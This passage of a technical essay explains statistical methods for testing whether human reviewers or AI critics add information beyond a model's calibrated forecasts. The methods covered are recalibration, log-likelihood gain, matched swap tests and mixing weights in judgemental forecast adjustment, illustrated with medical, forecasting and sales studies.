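and uses c, the recalibrated probability, in place of b. A slope s below 1 means the model was overconfident, so its probabilities should move towards the middle. A slope above 1 means it was underconfident.

The logistic encompassing regression includes this correction because α and β₁ can serve as a and s. Restricting the weights removes it. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, tested whether a statistical model of goals added information to bookmakers' final odds on Italian football matches. The test combined the two on a logarithmic scale, with weight w on the model and 1 − w on the bookmakers. The best value of w was 0 when w had to lie between 0 and 1, and −0.225 when it could be negative.

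Pitcan does not count this negative weight as added information. The bookmakers' probabilities for home wins were slightly underconfident, with a slope of 1.103, and the goals model's forecasts were even less decisive. Subtracting some of the goals model therefore sharpened the bookmakers' forecasts, but recalibrating them could have done the same without the goals model. On later matches, the negative weight reduced log loss by only 0.0006 nats, and the 95% confidence interval included zero.

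Isotonic recalibration can fix the model in Tom's example, but Platt scaling cannot, because no straight line in log-odds passes through all three points. Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher b never means a lower chance of being correct. The analyst groups past answers by b and computes the share correct in each group. If a group has a lower share than the group just below it in b, the analyst merges the two, and repeats this until the share never falls as b rises. For example, if equally large groups at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were correct 52%, 66%, 62% and 81% of the time, the middle two would merge and both would get 64%.

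This flexibility requires more data. With few past answers, the steps follow chance variation, and the lowest or highest group may get a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Log loss then becomes infinite if a single later answer in that group goes the other way. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it is usually the better choice when the company has a few hundred outcomes or fewer.

Either method should use earlier items than those in the test. A correction fitted to the test items also fits some of their chance variation, which makes the model look better than it would on new answers. The comparison then understates what the reviewer adds.

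Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated their baseline for each question using only earlier questions whose outcomes were already known. They fitted one Platt correction to all sources and a separate one to each source, then averaged the two sets of parameters, with equal weight once a source had 50 known outcomes. They left the baseline unchanged until 150 outcomes were available overall.

The choice of recalibration method made a small difference. The baseline's Brier score was 0.07573 with Platt scaling and 0.07556 with isotonic recalibration. The combined forecast scored 0.07319, but its last step was an isotonic recalibration, so the isotonic baseline is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the improvement is 3.1% rather than the 3.35% reported as the main result.

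### Why the combination needs recalibrating too

Recalibrating b does not ensure that a combination of b and r is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless one of them gets all the weight.

For example, suppose half of all answers are correct, and the model and the reviewer each have a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. The clues are independent given whether the answer is correct. Each clue leads to a calibrated probability of 0.8 or 0.2 that the answer is correct. When both probabilities are 0.8, their average is 0.8, but the answer is actually correct 94% of the time. When both are 0.2, it is correct only 6% of the time. The average is too cautious because it doesn't count the second clue as additional evidence when the two agree.

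The same thing happens in general. Let m = (1 − λ)b + λr, with λ between 0 and 1. The covariance between any calibrated forecast and the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so

Cov(m, y) = (1 − λ)Var(b) + λVar(r).

The variance of the average is smaller than this:

Var(m) = (1 − λ)Var(b) + λVar(r) − λ(1 − λ)Var(r − b).

Regressing y on m therefore gives a slope, Cov(m, y)/Var(m), greater than 1, whereas a calibrated forecast has a slope of exactly 1. The more the two forecasts disagree, the further their average must be moved from the middle to be calibrated. In the two-clue example, the slope is 1.47.

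Logistic regression gives the exact answer in this example if its weights are unconstrained. With α = 0 and a weight of 1 on each forecast's log-odds, two forecasts of 0.8 combine to 0.94. If the weights had to sum to one, the answer would still be 0.8. Ranjan and Gneiting instead take the linear average and recalibrate it with a flexible curve.

This affects studies that use averages to measure what an overseer adds. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) regressed the outcomes of forecasting questions on a market price and a language model's forecast, constraining the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. These weights are easy to interpret, but they make the combined forecast a weighted average. If both sources are calibrated, its score will understate how well the two could do together.

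### The log-likelihood gain

The coefficient β₂ shows how far a verdict moves the odds, but not how much the verdicts improve predictions overall. A reviewer who rejects one answer in 10,000 may have a very large coefficient and almost no effect on average. The log-likelihood gain measures the average effect:

gain = (1/n) Σ [ln p₁(yᵢ) − ln p₀(yᵢ)]

Here p₀(yᵢ) is the probability of item i's actual outcome under a regression on b alone, and p₁(yᵢ) is its probability under a regression on both b and r.

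If both regressions gave the true probabilities, the average gain over many items would equal the conditional mutual information between y and r given b,

I(y; r | b) = H(y | b) − H(y | b, r),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about y, measured as the lowest achievable log loss. This is zero only if r tells us nothing about y once we know b.

A regression can use only the patterns its formula allows. *Conditional probing* (2021), which introduced a method for measuring what a representation contains beyond a baseline, calls the resulting quantity usable information, defined relative to a chosen family of predictors. If the baseline is calibrated, the expected gain from a logistic regression cannot exceed the conditional mutual information, but it can be smaller, as it was for Ines without the interaction term. The expected gain can exceed the conditional mutual information when the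 baseline is miscalibrated, because it may include the improvement from recalibrating b.

Both predictors must have access to b. *Conditional probing* notes that comparing a predictor that uses only r with one that uses only b instead measures the difference in how much information each source provides on its own.

The gain is biased upwards when the analyst fits and scores the regressions on the same items. The larger regression can always match the smaller one by setting β₂ to zero, so the maximum-likelihood fit never gives a negative gain. If the reviewer adds nothing, 2n times the gain follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each added coefficient. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the expected gain from pure chance is

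(number of added coefficients) / (2n).

With 1,000 independent answers and one coefficient, chance alone produces an average gain of 0.0005 nats per answer, and a gain has to exceed 0.0019 to be significant at the 5% level. This bias becomes serious when the regression has many coefficients. If the company gives each of 50 reviewers a separate coefficient, chance alone will produce an average gain of 0.025 nats, more than half of what Ines contributed.

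The remedy is to score the regressions on items that played no part in fitting them. Pitcan, for instance, chose the weights on 2,280 matches and scored them once on 2,660 later ones. A company with less data can use cross-validation:

1. Divide the items into five parts, keeping all items that depend on the same ruling together.
2. Fit the recalibration and both regressions on four parts.
3. Compute the gain on the fifth part.
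4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test set, and average the gains over all items.

If a reviewer adds no information, the expected held-out gain is slightly negative, about 1/(2m) nats below zero per added coefficient when the analyst fits the regressions on m items. This is because the estimated coefficient is never exactly zero, and on new items it only adds noise. A small negative gain therefore does not show that the reviewer's verdicts are misleading.

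### A reviewer who should not overrule the model

Ines could usefully overrule the model at 0.6, where most of the answers she rejected were wrong. A reviewer can also add information when most of the answers she rejects are right. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and always gives a probability of 0.9, and 900 of the answers are correct. The model is calibrated, but b does nothing to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The reviewer's results are:

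| Verdict | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 800 | 752 | 48 | 94% |
| Reject | 200 | 148 | 52 | 74% |

Because b never varies, the regression cannot separate its effect from the constant, and the verdict is the only predictor left. The odds of a correct answer are 752/48 = 15.7 after an approval and 148/52 = 2.85 after a rejection. Their ratio is 5.5, so β₂ = ln 5.5 = 1.71.

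The model's log loss is 0.325 nats per answer. If the company instead uses 0.94 for approved answers and 0.74 for rejected ones, the log loss is 0.227 on the approved answers and 0.573 on the rejected ones. The average is

0.8 × 0.227 + 0.2 × 0.573 = 0.296,

so the gain is 0.029 nats per answer. Multiplying by 2n gives 58, compared with a 5% threshold of 3.84, and the expected bias of 0.0005 nats is negligible. The Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.084.

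Measuring accuracy would lead to the opposite conclusion. If the company treated every rejected answer as wrong, it would be right 804 times, on the 752 correct answers she approved and the 52 wrong ones she rejected. If it always trusted the model, it would be right 900 times. Even an answer she rejects is more likely to be right than wrong, so a rule chosen only to maximize accuracy would ignore her verdict.

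Her verdicts become useful when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose withholding a correct answer does the company one unit of harm and releasing a wrong answer does five. If the company releases everything, its 100 wrong answers do 500 units of harm. If it withholds what she rejects, the 48 wrong answers it releases do 240 units and the 148 correct answers it withholds do 148, for a total of 388. Following her verdicts is the least harmful policy whenever releasing a wrong answer does between about 2.8 and 15.7 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. The company should release everything if the ratio is below that range and withhold everything if it is above.

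## Tests that do not assume a regression formula

The regressions test special cases of a broader hypothesis: once we know what the model has, the overseer's judgement is independent of the outcome. In symbols,

H₀: y ⊥ r | x,

where ⊥ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", and x is whatever the analyst credits to the model. If H₀ is true, then among items with the same x, those the reviewer approves are correct exactly as often as those she rejects. A regression looks for one kind of departure from this, such as a constant shift in log-odds. Other tests leave the form of the departure open.

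### The model's output or its inputs

The analyst can let x be either the model's output b or everything the model was given, such as the customer's question and documents. Conditioning on b tests whether the reviewer adds anything to this model as the company runs it, which matters if the company is deciding whether to keep her. Conditioning on the inputs tests whether she knows something that no algorithm could work out from them, which matters if the company is deciding whether a better model could replace her.

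Suppose one reviewer catches errors by redoing the model's arithmetic. Her verdicts add information beyond b but not beyond the inputs, because the customer's documents already contained the figures. Another reviewer phones the customer and learns that he moved abroad in March, so her verdicts add information beyond both. A model that did arithmetic reliably could make the first reviewer redundant, but the second would still add information.

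### Swapping verdicts between matched items

Alur and colleagues designed a test of H₀, called ExpertTest, that needs no model of how the expert decides:

1. Find L pairs of items with identical x, or as close to identical as possible, using each item at most once.
2. Compute the expert's loss on these items, such as the share of her judgements that were wrong.
3. For each pair, toss a fair coin and exchange her two judgements if it lands heads. Leave the outcomes where they are, and compute the loss again.
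4. Repeat step 3 K times, starting from the real data each time.
5. Find the share of the K altered datasets with a lower loss than the real one, settling ties by coin toss. This share, plus a small correction of 1/(K + 1), is the p-value.

If H₀ is true and the two items in each pair have the same x, her two judgements were equally likely to have come in either order. The real loss is then equally likely to have any rank among the altered losses. If it is lower than almost all of them, her judgements match the outcomes in a way that x cannot explain.

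When verdicts and outcomes are both yes or no, a swap changes the loss only if the two items had different verdicts and different outcomes. In such a pair, the expert was either right about both items or wrong about both. The test therefore counts these two kinds of pair and checks whether a fair coin could plausibly produce the split. How heavily the loss weights false positives relative to false negatives makes no difference, because each of these swaps adds or removes one of each.

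When x is b, every pair of Ines's verdicts can match exactly, because the model gives only two probabilities. If the analyst pairs the 500 answers at 0.6 at random, Ines should be right about both answers in about 59 pairs and wrong about both in about 11. At 0.9, the expected numbers are 15 and 8. The totals are 74 and 19, a split that a fair coin would produce less than once in a million tries. Tom gives the same verdict to every answer with the same b, so no swap changes his loss and the test finds nothing.

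In the study of emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, x was the nine inputs to the risk score. A bad outcome meant that the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. The physicians were right if they admitted a patient who had a bad outcome or discharged one who did not. With 1,000 altered datasets, the results were:

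| Pairs | Physicians right about both | Physicians wrong about both | p-value | Pairs that did not match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 | 265 |

Only 44 of the 1,000 exactly matched pairs could affect the result, partly because physicians admitted 86% of all patients. Those 44 pairs split too unevenly for chance to be a plausible explanation, but the p-value does not measure how much the physicians knew.

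The physicians may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score. Some of their advantage could also have come from the exact laboratory readings. For example, the score sorts hemoglobin into six levels, so two "identical" patients could have had somewhat different readings. Alur and colleagues found similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways.

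### What the swap test assumes

When pairs match exactly and items are independent, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen significance level α plus 1/(K + 1). For inexact pairs, the expert must have been about equally likely to give her two judgements either way round. Let ε be the largest amount, across all pairs, by which the true probability of a swap differs from one half. The false alarm rate is then at most

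α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1).

With 500 pairs, the middle term is about 0.05 if ε is 0.0001 and 0.39 if ε is 0.001. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual rate may be far lower. Still, choosing L involves a trade-off, because more pairs make the test more sensitive but force the analyst to match less similar items.

Alur and colleagues prove that with a suitable number of pairs, the false alarm rate approaches α as the data grow, provided the expert's judgements change smoothly with x, even if the outcome does not. This assumption fails for a reviewer who follows a sharp rule, such as rejecting any answer that allows a deduction above $10,000. Answers that allow deductions of $9,990 and $10,010 look like a close match, but she would always approve the first and reject the second. If the law also changes at $10,000, the test will detect knowledge beyond the inputs, even though she used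 only the amount.

Close matches are also hard to find when x has many dimensions, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. Customers rarely send identical questions, and two questions that differ by one word may have different answers. The swap test is therefore much easier to apply to b than to a language model's inputs.

### Cases that no algorithm in a class can tell apart

Even the nine medical inputs produced groups too small to study one by one. In a sample of 2,893 of the patients there were 669 distinct combinations, most of them shared by only a handful of people. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, proposed larger groups. They choose a class of algorithms and call a group of items indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in the class,

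|Cov(f(x), y)| ≤ δ within the group,

where δ is a small tolerance. No algorithm in the class can then do much to separate good outcomes from bad ones inside the group. If the expert's judgements still covary with the outcome there, she is telling apart cases that look alike to the algorithms.

The choice of class determines where the test falls between the two versions of H₀. If the class contains only the company's model, each group is a set of answers with the same b, and if it contains every possible function, each group is a set of items with identical inputs. A useful class lies between these extremes, such as all small decision trees. If the class has only a few algorithms, the analyst can group items that get similar predictions from each algorithm. If the class is infinite, the analyst trains a predictor in rounds until no algorithm in the class can substantially improve it among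 items that get about the same prediction. Those sets of items are then the groups.

The method's first guarantee is that, within each group, a linear regression of the outcome y on the expert's judgement r has a lower mean squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least 4 Cov(r, y)² − 2δ when that quantity is positive. The 4 appears because the regression removes Cov(r, y)²/Var(r) of the error, and a judgement between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The second guarantee is that if a yes-or-no algorithm in the class fully explains the expert's signal in a group, the covariance between r and y there cannot exceed √(δ/2). With δ = 0.0002 this limit is 0.01, so a covariance clearly above 0.01 means that no such algorithm fully explains the signal. Analysts often cannot verify that their groups satisfy the definition, so the guarantees are better treated as a guide to where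 an expert might help.

The researchers tried the method on 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But on the 148 X-rays where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without one and correctly identified 84%, 73% and 93% of those with one. The algorithms' yes-or-no answers could not separate these patients, though their underlying scores might have, which would reduce the radiologists' contribution. The researchers took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, and those five may have shared habits with the three under study.

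In another test, people looked at photos of groups who had attempted an escape room and predicted whether each group had got out. The algorithms had only 33 features extracted from each photo, such as the number of people in it. A predictor built from decision trees up to five levels deep was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human judges. Within every set of photos that the predictor scored alike, the human predictions still gave information about which groups had got out.

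Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the bleeding patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, using a class of trees up to three levels deep, which reduced the 669 groups to seven. On 724 held-out patients, the physicians' decisions remained correlated with outcomes within the groups, and adding them lowered the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362. The researchers judged this improvement not significant because the two confidence intervals overlapped. But a test on the patient-by-patient differences would have been more sensitive, because both scores came from the same patients.

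Another policy used physicians selectively, letting them decide in only one of the seven groups and automating 86% of decisions. It cut the share of patients admitted from 77.0% to 53.6% among those who did not need to be in hospital, but also from 99.7% to 97.4% among high-risk patients. Guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of high-risk patients, so the policy may be unsuitable for real use even though it uses physicians where they seemed to add the most.

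### When the overseer's action changes the outcome

All these tests assume that the judgement does not affect the outcome, but oversight can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the company rewrites every answer the reviewer rejects, and y records whether the final version was correct. Verdicts and outcomes will then be related even if she rejects answers at random. The company can avoid this problem by scoring the model's original answer, even when the customer never saw it.

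*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to college advisers at Georgia State University, whose job was to change their students' outcomes. It paired students with similar administrative records and swapped the advisers' actions between them, instead of swapping predictions. It tested 20 kinds of action for links to both better and worse outcomes, because an adviser who notices that a student is in trouble will take steps that predict poor outcomes even if those steps help.

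Five actions were significantly related to grades or to enrollment the next term. They included developing a degree plan, which predicted high grades, and discussing problems with a student's progress, which predicted low grades. The five accounted for 67% of the 8,385 actions on record. The evidence for each was modest, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 after correction for the number of actions tested. Rare actions were harder to test because few pairs of students differed on them.

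Schechtman and colleagues prove that records, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish expertise of this kind. The advisers may have used private knowledge to choose the right students, or the actions may have helped anyone who received them. The action and the outcome could also share a cause, since a student who asks for help with next term's schedule probably already plans to return. The advisers' notes show that they considered personal circumstances and financial troubles missing from the records, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the others.

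### What the information is worth

A p-value does not tell a company how much better its decisions could be. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this directly. Let R( ) be the expected payoff of someone who makes the best possible use of the signals in the brackets. The value of adding the overseer to the model is

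R(b, r) − R(b).

This is the marginal value that Amin and colleagues define, stated in payoffs instead of losses. To estimate it, the analyst trains one predictor of the outcome on b alone and another on b and r, picks the best action under each, and averages the difference in payoff. As with the log-likelihood gain, the predictors need to be calibrated and scored on held-out items.

The value of a reviewer's verdicts depends on the payoff. The verdicts of the reviewer who should not overrule the model reduce harm by 112 units per 1,000 answers if releasing a wrong answer does five times as much harm as withholding a correct one, but they don't reduce it at all if both mistakes are equally harmful. A value of zero for one payoff therefore does not show that H₀ is true.

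Guo and colleagues applied the measure to deepfake detection, using judgements from 5,524 people and the Brier score as the payoff. They compared each source with all the available information, which consisted of the human judgements, the AI's predictions and seven video features, such as blurriness. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value and the human judgements about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so people lost more than half of the predictions' value when they used them.

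These percentages do not show how much the people could add to the AI. Their 15% may overlap with the AI's 65%, and they could add at most the remaining 35%. The two seemed to rely on different information. Knowing whether a video showed a flickering face would have helped the people more than the AI, while knowing whether it showed someone with dark skin would have helped the AI more.

The measure gives the value that information would have if people used it perfectly, which they may not do. In an experiment on house prices with 421 participants, Guo and colleagues compared two equally accurate AI models, one of which had been given two extra features that participants could not interpret. That model's predictions added about 1.8 times as much value to the participants' own estimates as the other model's did, but they reduced participants' average error only slightly more, by 6.24 percentage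 points compared with 5.96.

### A critic that reads what the model read

Many overseers are AI systems that see exactly what the base model saw. Let x be the question together with the model's answer, and suppose a critic computes its verdict from x, perhaps with some randomness. Then

I(y; r | x) = 0.

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves the equivalent for groups of models that exchange messages. If no participant has private evidence about the answer, the transcript adds no information about it beyond the shared context, however long the exchange. The proof excludes outside feedback, so it does not cover a critic that can look up the relevant ruling.

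A critic without outside sources can still be useful. The base model's b reduces everything in x to one number, and the critic may recover some of what b leaves out. In that case I(y; r | b) is positive even though I(y; r | x) is zero. Mutual information also assumes a reader who has unlimited computing power and knows how every kind of question relates to its correct answer, and who would therefore need neither the critic nor the base model.

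Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal reader with a limited one. They choose a family V of predictors that the reader can use, and define

H_V(y | x) = the lowest expected log loss that predictors in V can achieve from x,

I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x),

where H_V(y) is the lowest loss without x. If V contains every function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with normal errors of a fixed size, I_V is proportional to R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

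Computation can create usable information, even though it cannot create Shannon information under the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same Shannon information as the plain text because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An ordinary reader can use only the plain text. Similarly, a critic that finds a wrong step on page nine of a calculation creates usable information, because the error was already visible but few readers would have found it.

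*Conditional probing* extended the idea to information beyond a baseline, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same extension. For oversight, the quantity is

I_V(r → y | b) = H_V(y | b) − H_V(y | b, r).

The log-likelihood gain estimates this quantity when V is the set of logistic regressions. The analyst can also replace b with x. If V is limited, the result can then be positive even when the critic had no new information.

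The critic's contribution therefore depends on what the company could do without it. If the base model could find the same errors by checking its own work for as long as the critic runs, the company is paying for computation it could get from the base model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits communication between models only with gains over a baseline that uses at least as many resources. An analyst can apply the same standard here by computing b from repeated runs of the base model that together use as many resources as the critic.

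*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) draws a related distinction. Models that share a context can point out overlooked details and average out random variation, but they cannot supply a missing source. A later round of discussion may add new evidence or a new inference, or it may only apply a different threshold to the same evidence. A critic that just makes the system more cautious only changes the threshold, and recalibrating b could achieve the same effect with fewer resources.

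### Why every test needs an assumption

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when the conditioning variable is continuous, no useful test of H₀ works for every possible relationship between b, r and y. If a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which H₀ is true, then it also detects real information at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which H₀ is false, however large the sample. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting H₀ at random one time in 20.

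A continuous b never takes exactly the same value twice, and its distant decimal places could in principle contain whatever links the reviewer's verdict to the outcome. The verdict would then add nothing to b, but no finite sample could distinguish this case from one in which the reviewer has information that b lacks. Nobody expects a model's confidence to work this way, but a test must assume that it doesn't, or make some similar assumption, before it can detect anything.

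The theorem does not apply when b takes only a few values, because the analyst can test for independence separately at each value. A model that states its confidence in steps of 0.1 is therefore easy to test. But rounding a finer probability can make the test misleading. If the company stores 0.88 and 0.92 as 0.9, a reviewer who saw the original numbers and approved only those above 0.9 would appear to distinguish between answers with the same b.

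When b is continuous, the regressions rely on the right formula, and ExpertTest relies on judgements that change smoothly with x. Shah and Peters propose a compromise, the generalised covariance measure. It follows the steps of Clements and Harvey's test for the unrestricted regression, but the analyst can use any prediction method, including a neural network, to predict y and r from b before multiplying the residuals.

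The test is valid in large samples if the two predictions are accurate enough. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors, measured against the true averages of y and r for each b, must shrink faster than 1/n, so a good prediction of the reviewer's verdict can offset a poor prediction of the outcome. But the test detects only an average relationship. Like a single combination weight, it can miss information when a reviewer's approvals are a good sign at low values of b and an equally bad sign at high values.

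## Unknown mixing weights: when the overseer has seen the model's answer

A reviewer who sees the model's estimate before giving her own often settles somewhere between the two. Suppose the tax company's model puts a customer's bill at $5,000, and the reviewer would have said $6,000 on her own. After seeing the model's figure, she reports $5,300. The company's records contain the $5,000 and the $5,300, but not the $6,000.

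The simplest description of what she did is

r = (1 − w)b + ws,

where s is her own judgement and w, the mixing weight, is the weight she gave it. Here w is 0.3. The company usually does not know w, and she may not know it either.

The weight w is different from the combination weight λ. The overseer chooses w, the weight she gives her own judgement, before she reports. The analyst then estimates λ, the best weight on her report. For a given amount of knowledge, λ should be higher when w is lower.

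### How the mixing weight changes the coefficients

Suppose an analyst who could see s would find that

y = γ₁b + γ₂s + error.

Rearranging the mixing formula gives s = [r − (1 − w)b]/w. Substituting this for s gives the regression that the analyst can actually run:

y = [γ₁ − γ₂(1 − w)/w] b + (γ₂/w) r + error.

The coefficient on r is the coefficient s would have had, divided by w. The coefficient on b changes so that the sum of the two coefficients stays the same.

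Take y = 0.8b + 0.2s + error, with amounts in hundreds of dollars. Let the squared difference between s and b average 100 and the squared error average 16. The model's own mean squared error is then 20, and the results for four values of w are:

| Mixing weight (w) | Coefficient on b | Coefficient on r | Mean squared error of r as reported | Mean squared error of the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
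| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 2 | 17 | 16 |

The overseer has the same information in every row. Her reports are less accurate than the model's estimates when w = 0.5 and more accurate when w = 0.1, but only because she defers more to the model.

With w = 0.2, she gives her own judgement the optimal weight, so r is already the best combination and b gets no weight. The company still needs the model, because without its estimate to blend with her own, she would report s and her mean squared error would be 80. If the two forecasts were independent, b's zero weight would mean that the company could discard the model.

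With w = 0.1, she defers too much. The coefficient of 2 on r doubles her adjustment, and the −1 on b removes the extra copy of the model's estimate. Fair and Shiller's weights of 3 and −2 come from the same arithmetic, with w equal to one third.

Because 0.8 and 0.2 add up to one, λ in this example is 0.2/w, the weight her judgement deserves divided by the weight she gave it. A λ below 1 means she moved too far from the model and a λ above 1 means she did not move far enough, but λ does not measure how much she knows.

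### What a constant weight leaves intact

The analyst does not need to know w to test whether the overseer adds information, as long as w is constant and not zero. The part of r that b does not predict is w times the part of s that b does not predict. Multiplying a predictor by a fixed number changes its coefficient but not the size of its t-statistic or the improvement in fit. In the table, combining r with b always reduces the mean squared error from 20 to 16. A fixed upward or downward bias in the overseer's reports makes no difference either, because the regression's intercept absorbs it.

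The blend and the regression need to be on the same scale. If a reviewer averages probabilities and the analyst works in log-odds, the result holds only approximately.

A yes-or-no verdict can lose all the information a reviewer has beyond the model's answer. Suppose she approves an answer whenever her blended probability that it is correct is at least 0.5. If the model gives 0.9 and the weight w on her own judgment is 0.4, the blend is 0.54 even when she is certain that the answer is wrong. She will approve every answer the model scores at 0.9, so her verdicts on those answers cannot add information. If she reported the blended probability instead, the analyst could recover all of her information.

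### When the weight varies

Suppose two equally well-informed reviewers share the work in the example, one with w = 0.1 and the other with w = 0.5. Separate regressions give their reports coefficients of 2 and 0.4. A company that ranked reviewers by coefficient would rate the first reviewer five times as highly as the second, although the only difference is that she defers more to the model's answer.

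Pooling them in one regression loses information. If w varies independently of everything else, λ becomes

λ = (weight that s deserves) × E[w] / E[w²],

and the reduction in mean squared error is a fraction (E[w])²/E[w²] of what it would be with a constant w. For these two reviewers, that fraction is 0.09/0.13, or 69%. Giving each reviewer a separate coefficient recovers the rest. But if one reviewer's w varies from item to item, the analyst does not know which coefficient to use where.

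The weight may also depend on b. For example, a reviewer who knows nothing, and so always has an s of 0.5, might rely on the model only when it is confident. Her r is then a nonlinear function of b alone, so if the model is miscalibrated, she may appear to add information in a regression. This is the same mistake as crediting Tom for approving answers at 0.9, and flexible recalibration of b guards against it.

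In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured how people move towards AI advice. Their 377 participants looked at photos of faces, estimated the probability that each person was over 21, and could revise it after an AI recommended "over 21" or "under 21". People who disagreed with the AI moved part of the way towards its recommendation, and further the more strongly they had disagreed. People who already agreed hardly moved. On average, updating stopped at a prior probability of about 0.62 after an "over 21" recommendation and 0.31 after an "under 21" one.

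The recommendations contained no number, so w is not strictly defined here. But a constant weight on a fixed target would have pulled confident people back towards that target even when the AI agreed with them, and this did not happen. A w that is close to 1 when the AI agrees and lower when it disagrees describes the results better. Individuals also differed, and only 47% met the researchers' criteria for having such a stopping point.

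### When the overseer almost always defers

When w = 0, r equals b, so the regression cannot estimate a coefficient for r. The company then cannot tell whether the reviewer knows nothing or never uses what she knows.

Small values of w are also a problem because reports contain noise that does not shrink with w. Suppose the part of s that b does not predict has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the reviewer rounds her reports to the nearest 5 points. Rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. At w = 0.5, the regression keeps 92% of the gain it would have had without rounding, but this falls to 32% at w = 0.1 and 11% at w = 0.05. Asking for finer reports is an easy fix if reviewers can make such fine distinctions.

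### When only the final answer was stored

None of these tests is possible if the company overwrote b with r. A reviewer who changed nothing would then have a record exactly as good as the model's, and all of it would be credited to her in the file.

Economists face this problem with published forecasts. Legerstee (2012), in *Evaluating Econometric Models and Expert Intuition*, points out that a statistical model could account for anywhere from 0% to 100% of such a forecast. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, for example, almost always adjusts its model's output by hand and releases only the adjusted figures. Van Dijk and Franses (2019), in *Combining expert-adjusted forecasts*, make the same point about forecasts from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

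Franses (2006), in *Formalizing judgemental adjustment of model-based forecasts*, urged forecasters to keep logbooks of how and why they changed each forecast. He argued that without logbooks, nobody can learn from past errors and the experts cannot earn trust. The Dutch bureau has kept such logbooks internally since 1999.

A company that did not store b can try to rebuild it by rerunning the model on old questions. This works only if it still has the same model version, instructions and settings. With a different model, the reviewer will get credit for any information that was in the old model's output but is missing from the new one's.

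### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Sales forecasting has the longest record of overseers who see the model's answer before giving their own. Software predicts next month's sales of a product, a manager changes the figure, and a month later the company learns how much it sold.

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) proposed isolating the manager's contribution by regressing the manager's forecast on the model's and keeping the residual. In the mixing model, this residual is w times the new part of s, and it can be computed without knowing w. In five business forecasting situations, combining model and manager always beat either alone. In cross-validation, the combination raised R² by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two.

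They also assessed a simple rule that weights the model's forecast and the manager's at 50% each. The rule gives the manager's own judgement half the weight only if he has not seen the model's forecast. If he has already blended that forecast equally with his own judgement, averaging the result with the model's forecast again leaves his judgement with 25%. Franses likewise regards the rule as advice about combining forecasts, not about adjusting one that the expert has already seen. In his simulation of adjustments to US inflation forecasts, the rule performed very poorly.

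Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?*, applied Blattberg and Hoch's idea to a Dutch pharmaceutical company. Each month its head office generated forecasts from past sales and sent them to managers in 35 countries, who returned their own. Part of the managers' bonuses depended on how well they forecast. The test had three steps:

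1. Regress the manager's forecasts on the model's, and subtract the slope times the model's forecast from each of the manager's forecasts.
2. Regress actual sales on the model's forecast and this remainder.
3. Test whether the coefficient on the remainder is zero.

For forecasts one month ahead, the managers' contribution was significantly positive in 85 of the 171 combinations of country and product category and significantly negative in 12. Chance alone would produce about four of each at the 5% level. Yet the managers' forecasts were less accurate on average than the model's. The managers correspond to the overseer with w = 0.5 in the table of mixing weights, who has useful information but moves too far from the model.

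The count of 85 is probably too high. Franses and Legerstee pooled the products in each category and treated their errors as independent to simplify computation. Products in the same country often share a manager and a market, so the standard errors may be too small. Still, positive results outnumber negative ones seven to one, which correlated errors alone would not easily explain.

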